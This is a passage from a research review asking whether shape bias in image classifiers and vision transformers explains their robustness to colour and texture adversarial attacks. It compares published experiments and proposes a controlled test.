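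The advantage almost disappears against the three diffusion-based attacks, with at most 4% fewer added errors. ACA can distort an object's contours, and Jiang and colleagues criticise it for disrupting the structure of the original, so better use of shape might not help much against it. This explanation fits DiffPGD-MI less well if that attack mainly changes texture. If the debiased network resisted tAdv because it relies less on texture, it should also resist DiffPGD-MI.

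The debiased network also differs from the standard one in more than its use of shape. Li and colleagues' training improved results on both sketches and pictures of plain textures and materials, so the network had not learned to ignore texture. Its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was 17.4%, compared with 7.4% for ordinary training, but a network that relied mainly on shape should do much better. Style transfer had also given its training images the colours of other classes, so training on strange colours might explain some of the protection. However, adding stylized images to ordinary ones hardly improved robustness to hue in Kihara and colleagues' experiment.

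Neither study collected human labels for the attacked images. Both relied mainly on automatic measures of image quality, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA sometimes changes the object itself. People might therefore also label some of its successful attack images differently from the originals.

### What a transferred attack can show

The success rate of a transferred attack is a lower bound on the target network's worst-case error. Natural Color Fool makes the debiased network misclassify 34.4% of the images, so that network's worst-case error for colour changes of that kind is at least 34.4%. An attack computed directly on the network may cause many more errors. ACE, for example, fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 99% of images when computed directly but on 22% when computed on the transformer, and the transfer result alone would make the network look fairly robust.

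The choice of source network can matter as much as the difference between targets. The standard ResNet-50 misclassified 65.9% of the Natural Color Fool images computed on a small CNN, MobileNet-V2, but only 50.6% of those computed on ViT-B. This 15-point gap is about as large as the debiased network's 16-point advantage over the standard one. The debiased network may simply respond to different colours than ViT-B does, in which case colours chosen to fool ViT-B would often fail to fool it.

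Tests with small perturbations have already given a false impression of robustness. In Co and colleagues' experiment, the SIN-trained network held up well against patterns computed on ordinary networks but not against one computed on itself. Results from transferred colour and texture attacks can't rule out a similar weakness.

In face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) reports two kinds of test for a defence against semantic attacks. The defence raised accuracy by up to 50.9 points when the attacker did not know about it and computed the images on an undefended network. When the attacker targeted the defended network itself, accuracy fell to about 50% at the highest attack strengths tested. The strongly shape-biased networks of Lu and colleagues have not been tested against semantic attacks, as their study used only random noise and small gradient-based perturbations.

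*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four new attacks and found that current defences provide little robustness to attacks they were not trained on. That is a good reason to test shape-biased networks on more than Lp-bounded perturbations. But an overall score across different attacks can't show whether a network resists texture changes because it uses shape.

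### Textured patches searched on the network itself

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) came closest to the right experiment in *PatchAttack*. Their attack covers small parts of a photograph with square patches of texture and chooses them by querying the target network, so it doesn't rely on transfer from another network. To make the textures, they computed Gram matrices for training photographs of each ImageNet class, using only the regions that mattered most to a VGG-19's classification. They grouped the matrices into 30 clusters per class and generated a texture image from each cluster. A second network learns by trial and error where to place each patch, which texture to use and which part of that texture to cut out. Its reward increases with the probability that the target network assigns to the wrong class.

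They expected a network trained on stylized images to be the best defence, because the patches leave most of the object's shape visible. The table gives the results when the attacker chose in advance which wrong class the network should predict and could place up to ten patches. The last column gives the results for a network with adversarial training.

| | Standard ResNet-50 | "Shape-Network" | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
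|---|---|---|---|
| Success, patches of 2% of the image | 97.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% |
| Area covered | 7.8% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Queries | 15,728 | 17,443 | 22,196 |
| Success, patches of 4% of the image | 99.7% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Area covered | 10.0% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Queries | 8,643 | 9,229 | 13,932 |

Yang and colleagues report that the Shape-Network was no more robust than the standard network. Attacks on it needed more queries and larger areas, as the texture explanation predicts, but the differences were tiny.

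However, the Shape-Network was probably not very shape-biased. The paper describes it as trained on Stylized-ImageNet, but its clean accuracy is 73.7% in the results table (77.7% in the text), close to the standard network's 72.8%. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylized images, which scored 0.81, has an accuracy of about 60%. An accuracy above 70% suggests that the Shape-Network was also trained on ordinary photographs and is most likely Shape-ResNet. If so, this experiment also compared two networks with almost the same preference for texture.

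The adversarially trained network may be a better example of shape bias, since such networks tend to have high shape-bias scores. It was harder to push toward a chosen class. With 4% patches, the attack needed about 60% more queries and a third more area than on the standard network. This fits the texture-bias explanation, but the network is also deeper than the standard one, and its clean accuracy was only 61.6%. It was also much easier to fool than the standard network when any wrong answer counted. Plain coloured rectangles covering 0.48% of the image on average reduced its accuracy to zero, whereas the standard ResNet-50 needed 5.4%.

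Untargeted attacks didn't need texture, since a few plain grey rectangles were enough to reduce the standard network's accuracy to zero. In targeted attacks, plain coloured rectangles succeeded on only 25.9% of images, so the attacker usually needed the class-specific patterns in the patches. It is less clear whether those patterns work as textures, because a patch covering 4% of a 224-pixel image is about 45 pixels wide, which is large enough to contain an eye or part of a wheel.

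### Colour attacks on greyscale images

*Natural Color Fool* did not test a shape-biased ResNet-50 in its main comparisons, but it tested a defence that converts the attacked image to greyscale. The attacker computed the images on Inception v3 and used them against VGG-19, whose close relative VGG-16 has one of the strongest texture biases among common CNNs.

| Attack | VGG-19, colour images | VGG-19, greyscale images |
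|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 34.4% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 31.1% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 45.8% | 33.6% |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 37.9% |

Greyscale conversion more than doubles the error on clean images, but it removes most of the error added by Natural Color Fool and cAdv. Natural Color Fool adds 46 points to the error on colour images and 11 on greyscale ones. cAdv adds 12 points on colour images and 1 on greyscale ones, probably because it preserves lightness and so leaves the greyscale version of an image almost unchanged. ReColorAdv loses little of its effect, so some of its changes must survive the conversion.

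The greyscale conversion preserves patterns of light and dark and doesn't teach the network anything about shape. Most of the harm from the larger colour attacks therefore seems to depend on the new colours, and a network can avoid much of it while still relying on texture. The attacker did not know about the conversion and could do better by searching for colours that change the greyscale image, but that would no longer be purely a colour attack.

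The same study tried the attacks on five adversarially trained networks. These have high shape-bias scores, so they should have done better than ordinary networks if such scores protected against recolouring. ColorFool added 26 to 28 points to the error of the three networks built to withstand white-box attacks, but only 18 to that of a standard ResNet-50. The hue and saturation shift raised the error of all four by about the same amount. Natural Color Fool added 40 points for the standard network and 32 to 40 for the other three. Only ReColorAdv, whose changes are small, did clearly less damage to these three, adding about 4 points compared with 8 for the standard network.

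The other two networks, trained on perturbations computed on other networks, did better. ColorFool added 9 and 6 points to their error, and Natural Color Fool added 25 and 23. But both are Inception-type networks, and an ordinary Inception v3 did nearly as well against images computed on a ResNet-18, where ColorFool added 9 points and Natural Color Fool 29, so their design may matter more than their training. These are all transfer results, and the networks differ in several ways, but there is no clear sign here that a high shape-bias score protects against large changes of colour.

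### Random textures are an average-case test

Networks trained only on Stylized-ImageNet resist foreign textures that were not chosen to fool them. One such ResNet-50 reached 79% top-5 accuracy on new stylized images, far higher than an ImageNet-trained network. But the test images were made by the same procedure as the training images, and each photograph appeared in only one random style.

An attacker could restyle the same photograph with many different paintings. If success in each style were independent, a network with 79% accuracy would classify a photograph correctly in all ten of ten styles only about 9% of the time. The true figure would be higher, since some photographs are easy in almost any style. Still, a network with high accuracy on one random style per image can be much less accurate against an attacker who searches for a style that fools it.

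The shape-bias score has the same limitation because it is computed on a fixed set of images, without searching for the most harmful texture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) uses these images to measure "texture deception", which is how often a network names a familiar texture when it covers an object from a class the network wasn't trained on. This is also an average-case measure. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that a model can in theory overfit a fixed dataset, while an ideal adaptive attack would avoid this problem because it responds to the model.

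### A test that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would compare ResNet-50s that differ in shape bias but have the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues assembled 32 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s for their own comparison, including some with shape-oriented and some with adversarial training, so part of the work would only require new attacks on existing networks. At least these kinds of training would be useful:

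| Training | Purpose in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Baseline |
| Photographs with random colour changes only | Effect of practice with strange colours |
| Photographs with increasing shares of stylized images | Several levels of shape bias |
| Style-transfer images with shape labels | High shape bias |
| The same images with texture labels | Same practice with odd pictures, but low shape bias |

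The last two networks are the most important, because they would train on identical images and differ only in which cue gives the right answer. Li and colleagues have already trained such a pair. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) offers more levels of shape bias, since edge maps produced a stronger bias than stylized images, and stylized edge maps produced a stronger one still. However, training on edge maps alone may reduce accuracy on photographs, which would make the networks harder to match. To remove the remaining differences, the researchers could count only photographs that every network classifies correctly before the attack.

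The shape-bias score shouldn't be the only measure of shape use. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that scores rose substantially in 86 networks when texture outside the object was removed from the cue-conflict images, although the shapes stayed the same. Training on stylized images raised scores on the original images by about as much as removing this texture did for standard networks. The training may therefore have weakened the influence of texture without improving the use of shape. Kim and colleagues' separate measures of sensitivity to shape and texture would help to distinguish these two effects.

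The researchers should compute the colour and texture attacks separately for each network. For colour, they could try every degree of hue to find the worst single tint exactly, then run a stronger attack that recolours regions but keeps lightness fixed. For texture, they could blend a greyscale pattern from another class into the object's surface while preserving its outline and average colour. Choosing the pattern from a fixed collection, rather than optimising individual pixels, would avoid the problem with tAdv, whose classification loss can add an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

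For each photograph, the researchers should record the weakest attack that changes the network's answer, because a very strong attack fools every network and hides the differences between them. They should also test each network on images that fooled the others. If these images succeed where the direct search failed, the search was too weak. People would then have to name the objects in the attacked pictures. These participants would need to be screened for colour blindness, as Fazlija and colleagues did when they evaluated colour attacks.

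According to the toy model, the less a network relies on texture, the stronger a texture attack should need to be to succeed. The attack should also need to be stronger against the network trained with shape labels than against the one trained with texture labels. If both predictions held, and colour training alone did not give the same protection, this would be strong evidence that texture bias explains vulnerability to texture attacks. An attack that bends an object's contours would be a further check, since networks that rely more on shape should be more vulnerable to it.

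The texture-bias explanation would be wrong for these attacks if the shape-biased networks failed at the same attack strengths as the others, provided that the independent measures confirmed that they used more shape and less texture. Better results under transfer alone would not change this conclusion. For colour attacks, the important comparison is with the network trained on random colour changes. If that network resisted recolouring as well as the shape-biased ones while still preferring texture, reducing texture bias would not be necessary for protection. If the shape-label network also resisted recolouring no better than the texture-label network, texture bias would not explain the colour attacks, even if it explained the texture attacks.

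## Is shape bias the cause when a network is more robust?

Shape bias is probably not the cause in most cases. When researchers have separated shape bias from the training that produces it, robustness has mostly depended on the training. Training on edge drawings makes a network rely more on shape without making it more robust to corruptions. Adversarial training increases both robustness and shape bias, possibly because it suppresses fine detail. These experiments tested corruptions and small perturbations, so they are only indirect evidence about colour and texture attacks.

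The idea that shape bias protects networks goes back to Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on stylized images raised shape bias and robustness together. They concluded that it "improves model robustness in a very general way". But stylizing photographs also gives a network much more varied images to learn from. If the variety produces the robustness, shape bias is a by-product, and raising it in some other way shouldn't help. The explanation's fourth claim, that errors come from a mismatch between the cues networks use and the cues people use, faces the same problem, because even if shape-biased networks resisted colour and texture attacks, something else in their training might be responsible.

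### Edge maps instead of paintings

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues raised shape bias without style transfer. They ran an edge detector over the training photographs to produce edge maps, black-and-white drawings that keep an object's contours but almost none of its texture.

They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained each network for 75 epochs on one kind of altered image and for another 75 on altered images and ordinary photographs together. For the ordinary photographs, they also replaced the mean and spread of the network's internal responses with random values, which has a similar effect to changing the picture's style. The baseline in the table below apparently lacked this step. All the networks classified about 87% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy can't explain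 the differences between them.

The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
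| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization makes networks more robust because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product. In their experiments, training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on stylized photographs raised that accuracy by 13 points. The most robust network trained on images that blended a stylized edge map and the original photograph in equal parts. The blending restored natural texture, and this network had the lowest shape-bias score of the five trained on altered images. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs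 worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

Their case depends partly on measuring shape bias by the number of shape answers. By that count, the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. The usual score reverses the order, because the stylized network gave only two texture answers. A defender of the texture explanation could argue that robustness comes from ignoring texture, whether or not the network gets better at recognising shape. The best evidence against this argument is the blended network, which gave more texture answers than the stylized network but was slightly more robust. Three of the networks also have scores between 0.90 and 0.94 but differ by six points in accuracy on corrupted images. The scores are rough, though, because they come from only 100 cue-conflict images.

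The edge-map network also relies more on shape by a second measure. When Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the squares, that network classified 11% correctly, compared with 18% for the stylized network and 31% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The main result also held for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, and for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes. In each case, combining edge maps with stylized photographs produced more shape answers than stylized photographs alone, but accuracy on corrupted images was about 3 to 6 points lower.

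Corruptions may be an unfair test of a network trained on edge maps, because noise creates false edges and blur weakens real ones. A network that depends on contours could do badly on both and still handle a change of texture well. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that shape bias makes networks robust in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that it protects them from texture attacks.

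Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already has many of the features it needs to classify blurred images and recognize shapes. They froze its filters and retrained only the normalization layers' scale and shift parameters, which strengthen or weaken existing responses. Retraining these parameters on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43% to 77%, and retraining them on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Hermann and colleagues had likewise decoded an object's shape from the internal responses of texture-biased networks. Training for shape may therefore mostly change how much weight a network gives to features it already has. Whether the new weighting is more robust depends on how easily an attack or a corruption can disturb those features.

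### Thirty-nine kinds of augmentation

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, compared a much wider range of training images. They trained one ResNet-50 for each of 39 augmentations, such as darkening, rotating or warping the picture, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Each network trained on both the original images and the altered copies. They tested the networks on 17 datasets in two groups. The style group consists of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized images and cue-conflict images. The noise group has 12 datasets of images with digital degradations such as noise and blur.

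As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the style group and fell on the noise group. Part of the rise is built into the comparison, because the style group includes the cue-conflict images used to calculate the shape-bias score. A network that chooses the shape more often on those images gets both a higher score and more correct answers. The trade-off between the two groups is also not strict, since shifting training images sideways raised accuracy on both, from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group.

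This trend gives the texture explanation some support, because an attack that covers an object with a new texture but leaves its outline alone resembles the changes in the style group. The best-known texture attack, tAdv, is closer to the noise group because it mostly adds faint, fine-grained detail. More shape bias could therefore help against the kind of attack the explanation describes, but do nothing against tAdv or even make the network more vulnerable to it.

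Recolouring is harder to classify. Stylized images have unusual colours as well as unusual textures, but Kihara and colleagues found that training on them hardly improved accuracy on images with shifted hues. In any case, Golpayegani and colleagues used fixed sets of images, so their results concern average-case robustness.

### Adversarial training as a source of shape bias

Robustness and shape bias are also associated when researchers train for robustness and measure shape bias afterwards. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three kinds of CNN against small perturbations with a limited L2 norm. This training does not directly reward the use of shape, but the shape-bias score rose from 0.26 to 0.65 for AlexNet, from 0.25 to 0.66 for GoogLeNet and from 0.22 to 0.70 for ResNet-50.

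To test whether the networks had come to depend on shape, Chen and colleagues showed them images with little shape or little texture. They used only photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version classified correctly, so both start from 100% accuracy. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary network and the second for the adversarially trained one.

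| Test images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled squares | 35% → 17% | 50% → 31% | 58% → 34% |
| Stylized | 6% → 9% | 14% → 13% | 11% → 16% |
| Black and white only | 20% → 35% | 43% → 45% | 17% → 54% |
| Silhouettes | 8% → 9% | 10% → 24% | 4% → 22% |

Scrambling an image destroys its layout but keeps local patterns, and it hurt every adversarially trained network more than its standard counterpart. The results for images with little texture are less consistent. Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks did better on all three kinds of low-texture image, but the adversarially trained GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylized images and hardly improved on black-and-white ones.

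Kihara and colleagues found the opposite in a ResNet-34. Despite its high shape-bias score, their adversarially trained network classified only 29.8% of black-and-white images correctly, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary network. On edge drawings, the figures were 4.4% and 10.8%. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean photographs explains only part of these gaps. The two teams used different perturbation limits in training and different software to make the black-and-white images, which may account for some of the disagreement. Adversarial training reliably makes a network choose shape over texture when the two conflict, but it doesn't always improve the network's recognition of objects from shape alone.

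### Why the two might appear together

Chen and colleagues found that smoother filters may make a network both more robust and more shape-biased. They measured each filter's smoothness by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is lower for smoother filters. The average was 110 in the standard AlexNet and 64 in the robust one. In GoogLeNet it was 37 and 23. When they added random noise to photographs, the standard AlexNet's first-layer filters let the noise through, but the robust version's smoother filters mostly blocked it.

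A filter that averages neighbouring pixels turns a fine pattern of 120, 136, 120, 136 into a flat 128, but it still registers an edge where the values jump from 50 to 200. It flattens the fine pattern whether that pattern is the grain of a fabric or an adversarial perturbation. Smoother filters would therefore make a network both more robust to small perturbations and less sensitive to fine texture, without either effect causing the other.

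But this can't be the whole mechanism, because ResNet-50's total variation rose slightly, from 18 to 20, even though its shape-bias score rose the most of the three networks.

Chen and colleagues also classified each channel as an object, part, texture or colour detector by comparing its responses with images in which people had labelled these features. The adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet had roughly twice as many colour detectors, and 28% and 20% fewer object detectors respectively. Even texture detectors increased, by 7% and 34%. However, the type assigned to a channel is a poor guide to what it does. When Chen and colleagues switched off texture channels one at a time, the networks lost correct shape answers as well as texture answers.

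More colour detectors might make a network easier to fool by recolouring, and some adversarially trained networks do fail badly on this kind of attack. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour search fooled one such network on most CIFAR-10 images. They did not measure its shape bias, but it was probably shape-biased, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which other adversarially trained networks relied heavily on shape on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. If it was, its shape bias gave it very little protection against the attack.

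Kihara and colleagues measured shape bias and dependence on colour in the same ImageNet network. Their adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on shifted hues, and it kept only 75% of its accuracy in greyscale, compared with 84% for the ordinary network. They suggest that suppressing fine texture may lead a network to rely more on the remaining cues, including colour. These are average-case tests, but they show that a high shape-bias score and a strong dependence on colour can occur together.

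### Fragile features and fine detail

Two rival explanations of adversarial examples do not centre on the contrast between shape and texture. One is that networks rely on fragile features, which predict the class well in images like the training data but fail when the images change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A fragile feature could equally be a texture, a faint contour or a colour.

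The toy model shows what this means for a shape-biased network. As before, let both cues start at 1, so the margin is 1, and let w be the weight on texture. If an attack can lower the texture cue by D_T and the shape cue by D_S, the margin falls by

w·D_T + (1 − w)·D_S.

Suppose the attack can lower texture by 1.5 and shape by 0.5. A network with w = 0.8 then loses 1.3 and gives a wrong answer, while a network with w = 0.2 loses 0.7 and still answers correctly. If the attack can instead lower shape by 1.5 and texture by 0.5, the results reverse and the shape-biased network fails. Shape bias therefore protects a network only from attacks that disturb texture more than shape.

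It isn't obvious whether shape or texture is easier to disturb with small pixel changes. A high-contrast outline survives them, but shifting brightness by a few levels can break up the boundary between two similar greys. So if the fragile-features account is right, changing a network's preference between them will often replace one set of weaknesses with another. Co and colleagues found this when they attacked networks trained on stylized images.

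A feature's fragility also depends on what the attacker can change. The blue of a large patch of sky is stable if no pixel value can move by more than 8 levels, but very fragile if the attacker can recolour the sky. Training against small perturbations doesn't penalise a network for using such colours, and might make it use them more. This could explain why adversarially trained networks fail when the hue changes.

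The other rival explanation concerns high frequencies, which are changes in brightness or colour over just a few pixels. Mummadi and colleagues cite Jo and Bengio (2017) and Yin and colleagues (2019), who used Fourier analysis to argue that networks rely on this fine detail and on the surface statistics of images. Fine detail overlaps with texture but isn't the same thing. The patches on a giraffe are a coarse texture, and a sharp outline contains plenty of fine detail. If reliance on fine detail is the problem, a shape-biased network should resist small perturbations only if its training also reduced that reliance. Even then, shape bias shouldn't help against a smooth recolouring of a large region, because most of that change is coarse.

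Kihara and colleagues' measurements allow a partial check. They added random noise with only very fine detail and recorded how much accuracy each ResNet-34 lost. The last column shows robustness to PGD attacks as the area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape-bias score | Points lost to fine noise | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 29.6 | 6.2 |
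| Random noise added | 0.26 | 16.2 | 11.5 |
| Labels and edge-drawing teacher | 0.27 | 35.5 | 7.5 |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 0.38 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.43 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.57 | 1.5 | 24.1 |

Neither shape bias nor sensitivity to fine noise predicts robustness to PGD well. Training on stylized images cut the accuracy lost to fine noise by about two thirds, but PGD still did almost as much damage as before. The network with the edge-drawing teacher lost the most accuracy to fine noise but was slightly more robust to PGD than the ordinary network. Random noise is an average-case test, and a network that ignores most fine patterns may still respond strongly to the few that an attacker finds.

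Gavrikov and Keuper report that a bias toward high frequencies, or fine detail, surprisingly correlates with better generalization, so relying on fine detail isn't simply a defect. No single bias they tested could explain generalization by itself.

The fragile-features account is compatible with every row of the table, partly because any feature an attack disturbs counts as fragile, so the account predicts little in advance. The texture explanation is more specific and therefore easier to refute. For small perturbations, most of the evidence so far is against it.

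### Newer methods that raise both

Several newer methods raise shape bias and report better robustness, as one would expect if shape bias were protective. In *Shift from Texture-bias to Shape-bias*, He, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images of objects with warped outlines. Their method extracts an edge map from a photograph and warps it by randomly moving the points of a grid laid over it. A generator then makes a new image from the warped edges and a blurred copy of the photograph. This training raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 0.21 to 0.71. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network classified 35.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 30.8% for one with standard adversarial training.

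However, this defence also repaints the test images. The classifier receives a picture generated from an edge map and a blurred copy of the attacked photograph, so much of the perturbation may be gone before the classifier sees anything. He and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10, and the results suggest that this step matters more than shape bias:

| Version of the method | Clean images | Under PGD |
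|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| Without warping | 81.1% | 48.4% |
| Without the edge maps | 87.7% | 0.0% |

Warping, which is supposed to create the shape bias, added only 2.5 points. The edge maps accounted for nearly all of the gain. They also involve a threshold that turns each pixel fully on or off. Small changes to the image usually don't alter the result, so a gradient-based attack can stall unless it replaces the threshold with a smooth approximation.

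He and colleagues tested several kinds of small perturbation, along with common corruptions and backdoors (triggers that an attacker hides in the training data). They did not test a colour or texture attack, and they warn that the method may not work when patches severely damage an object's shape.

Kihara and colleagues limit their claims about adversarial attacks to changes of at most 1 level out of 255. Across five CNN designs, adding the event-camera teacher improved robustness in 19 of 30 comparisons, and most of the exceptions were in the two largest networks. One of their controls suggests that better use of shape isn't necessary for this gain. A teacher trained on differences between slightly shifted greyscale copies of an image raised robustness to PGD to 10.2, compared with 8.9 for the event-camera teacher. Yet the resulting network recognised sketches less accurately than an ordinary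 one (20.5% compared with 23.7%).

The gains in accuracy on shifted hues, which they measured without searching for the worst hue, didn't track the shape-bias score either.

Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a causal link. They trained networks on images that improve from a newborn's view to an adult's. To simulate poor contrast vision, they removed the weakest frequency components from each image, using a threshold that fell as training went on. This step alone raised the shape-bias score from 0.34 to 0.73, whereas blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The contrast step also contributed most of the robustness to small perturbations and to most corruptions.

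Shape bias may have caused that robustness, or the network may have learned to ignore faint detail. Lu and colleagues' control experiment could help distinguish these explanations. When they trained the network on the same degraded images in random order, it classified images by shape less often. If both versions proved equally robust to an attack, shape bias would be very unlikely to explain their robustness.

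Some other reports of robustness concern different problems. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) targets common corruptions, and *ODF-Net* (2026) reports that its method improves robustness to them. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) makes a network more shape-biased by letting fewer units respond at once. It defines robustness as resistance to the misleading textures in cue-conflict images, which it explicitly distinguishes from resistance to adversarial attacks. A network that prefers shape is almost automatically robust by that definition.

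In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) tried not to favour either shape or texture. They added a component that adjusts how much different features contribute for each image. They report better robustness to corruptions, style changes and adversarial attacks, which suggests that a flexible mix of cues can work at least as well as a fixed preference for shape.

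The best evidence that shape bias has some effect of its own still comes from two networks that Li and colleagues trained on the same images, one with shape labels and one with texture labels. The network with shape labels resisted very small perturbations somewhat better, which more varied images can't explain, but most of the vulnerability remained despite its preference for shape.

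## Do vision transformers withstand these attacks better?

Colour attacks computed on the target network itself fool vision transformers about as often as they fool a ResNet-50. Some transformers resist colour attacks computed on other networks, while others are about as vulnerable to them as ordinary CNNs. Training seems to explain more of this difference than attention does, and there is little sign that the difference follows the shape-bias score. There is much less evidence on texture attacks.

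### Are transformers less biased towards texture?

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that DeiT-S, a small transformer trained with heavy image augmentation, was more shape-biased on the cue-conflict test than a ResNet-50 of about the same size. Attention may help transformers use overall shape because it connects distant parts of an image. But the difference may instead come from augmentation, which Hermann and colleagues had found was enough on its own to raise a ResNet-50's shape-bias score.

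Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet alone, and its shape-bias score reached 0.93, close to the human score of 0.96 and above the 0.81 of the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on such images. But the transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5%, compared with 60.2% for that ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues also report that shape-focused training leaves transformers vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as it does CNNs, so a nearly human shape-bias score doesn't make a transformer robust.

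They also found that one transformer can have two shape-bias scores. A transformer usually gathers the information for its answer in a "class token", an extra element that it processes along with the image patches. Naseer and colleagues added a "shape token" and trained it to imitate the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. In DeiT-S, the class token had an accuracy of 75.3% and a shape-bias score of 0.39, while the shape token had 67.7% and 0.47. Because both tokens draw on the same image patches in the same network, computing a texture attack separately against each would be a fairly clean test of whether the preference for shape gives any protection, after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

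Burgert and colleagues' suppression experiment measured reliance rather than preference. They divided images into a coarse or fine grid and shuffled the squares. The table shows how much accuracy transformers, two CNNs and people kept after the shuffling. A higher figure means less dependence on the disrupted layout.

| | Parameters | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
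| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 million | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 29 million | 94% | 61% |
| ViT | 87 million | 93% | 64% |
| Swin | 88 million | 92% | 71% |
| DeiT | 87 million | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP ViT | 87 million | 96% | 76% |
| People | | 97% | 76% |

The plain vision transformer (ViT) performs almost the same as the two CNNs, although it is three times their size. Burgert and colleagues conclude that transformers are not inherently more shape-oriented. ViT, DeiT and CLIP ViT share the same basic design and number of parameters, but their results range from 64% to 76% when local shape is disrupted. Training must account for most of that 12-point spread, which is much wider than the two-point gap between the plain ViT and the modern ResNet-50.

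CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that language supervision is the reason. It may contribute, but DeiT, which is trained without captions, came within three points of CLIP.

Kim and colleagues found that the type of attention also affects how sensitive a transformer is to shape. Swin applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT combines attention with convolution. On the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, both were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. Relating distant patches from the start, as the plain ViT does, is apparently not the best way to learn shapes, perhaps because a network first needs to assemble good local contours. The ranking depends on the test, however. On cue-conflict images, Swin preferred shape less than the ViT did, and CMT differed little from the ViT.

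### Data and language supervision

Large transformers usually learn from far more than ImageNet, which makes it hard to tell the effect of their design from that of their data. Gavrikov and Keuper cite two earlier studies for a trend in which more training data goes with more shape bias: a 2021 comparison of human and machine vision by Geirhos and colleagues, and a 2023 paper on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. But Gavrikov and Keuper also found that a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional photographs had a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the ordinary version, although it generally performed better.

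Gavrikov and Keuper kept the data fixed in a smaller comparison of ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet. The five training methods included DeiT's recipe and learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. They describe the results as consistent with those for ResNet-50, where no single bias explained how well a network generalized. This comparison is fairer than one between a giant transformer and an ordinary ResNet-50, but it includes few transformers, and their training methods still differ from those of most of the ResNets.

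Vision transformers can prefer shape without language supervision. Kim and colleagues tested three transformers from OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and three from DINOv2, which learned from images alone. On REFINED-BIAS, all six preferred shape by a statistically significant margin. On cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 transformers did too, but only one of the OpenCLIP transformers did. Statistical significance does not mean that the preference is large.

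Information about the meaning of class names does not stop a network from using colour either. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of language guidance to training with ordinary labels. One encourages a network to represent two classes as similar if their descriptions are similar. The other passes the network's features through a frozen part of a language model. In one test, they gave each CIFAR-10 class its own tint. Accuracy was 16.5% without guidance and 18.2% and 18.5% with the two kinds, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks evidently learned to depend on the tint, and guidance barely reduced that dependence.

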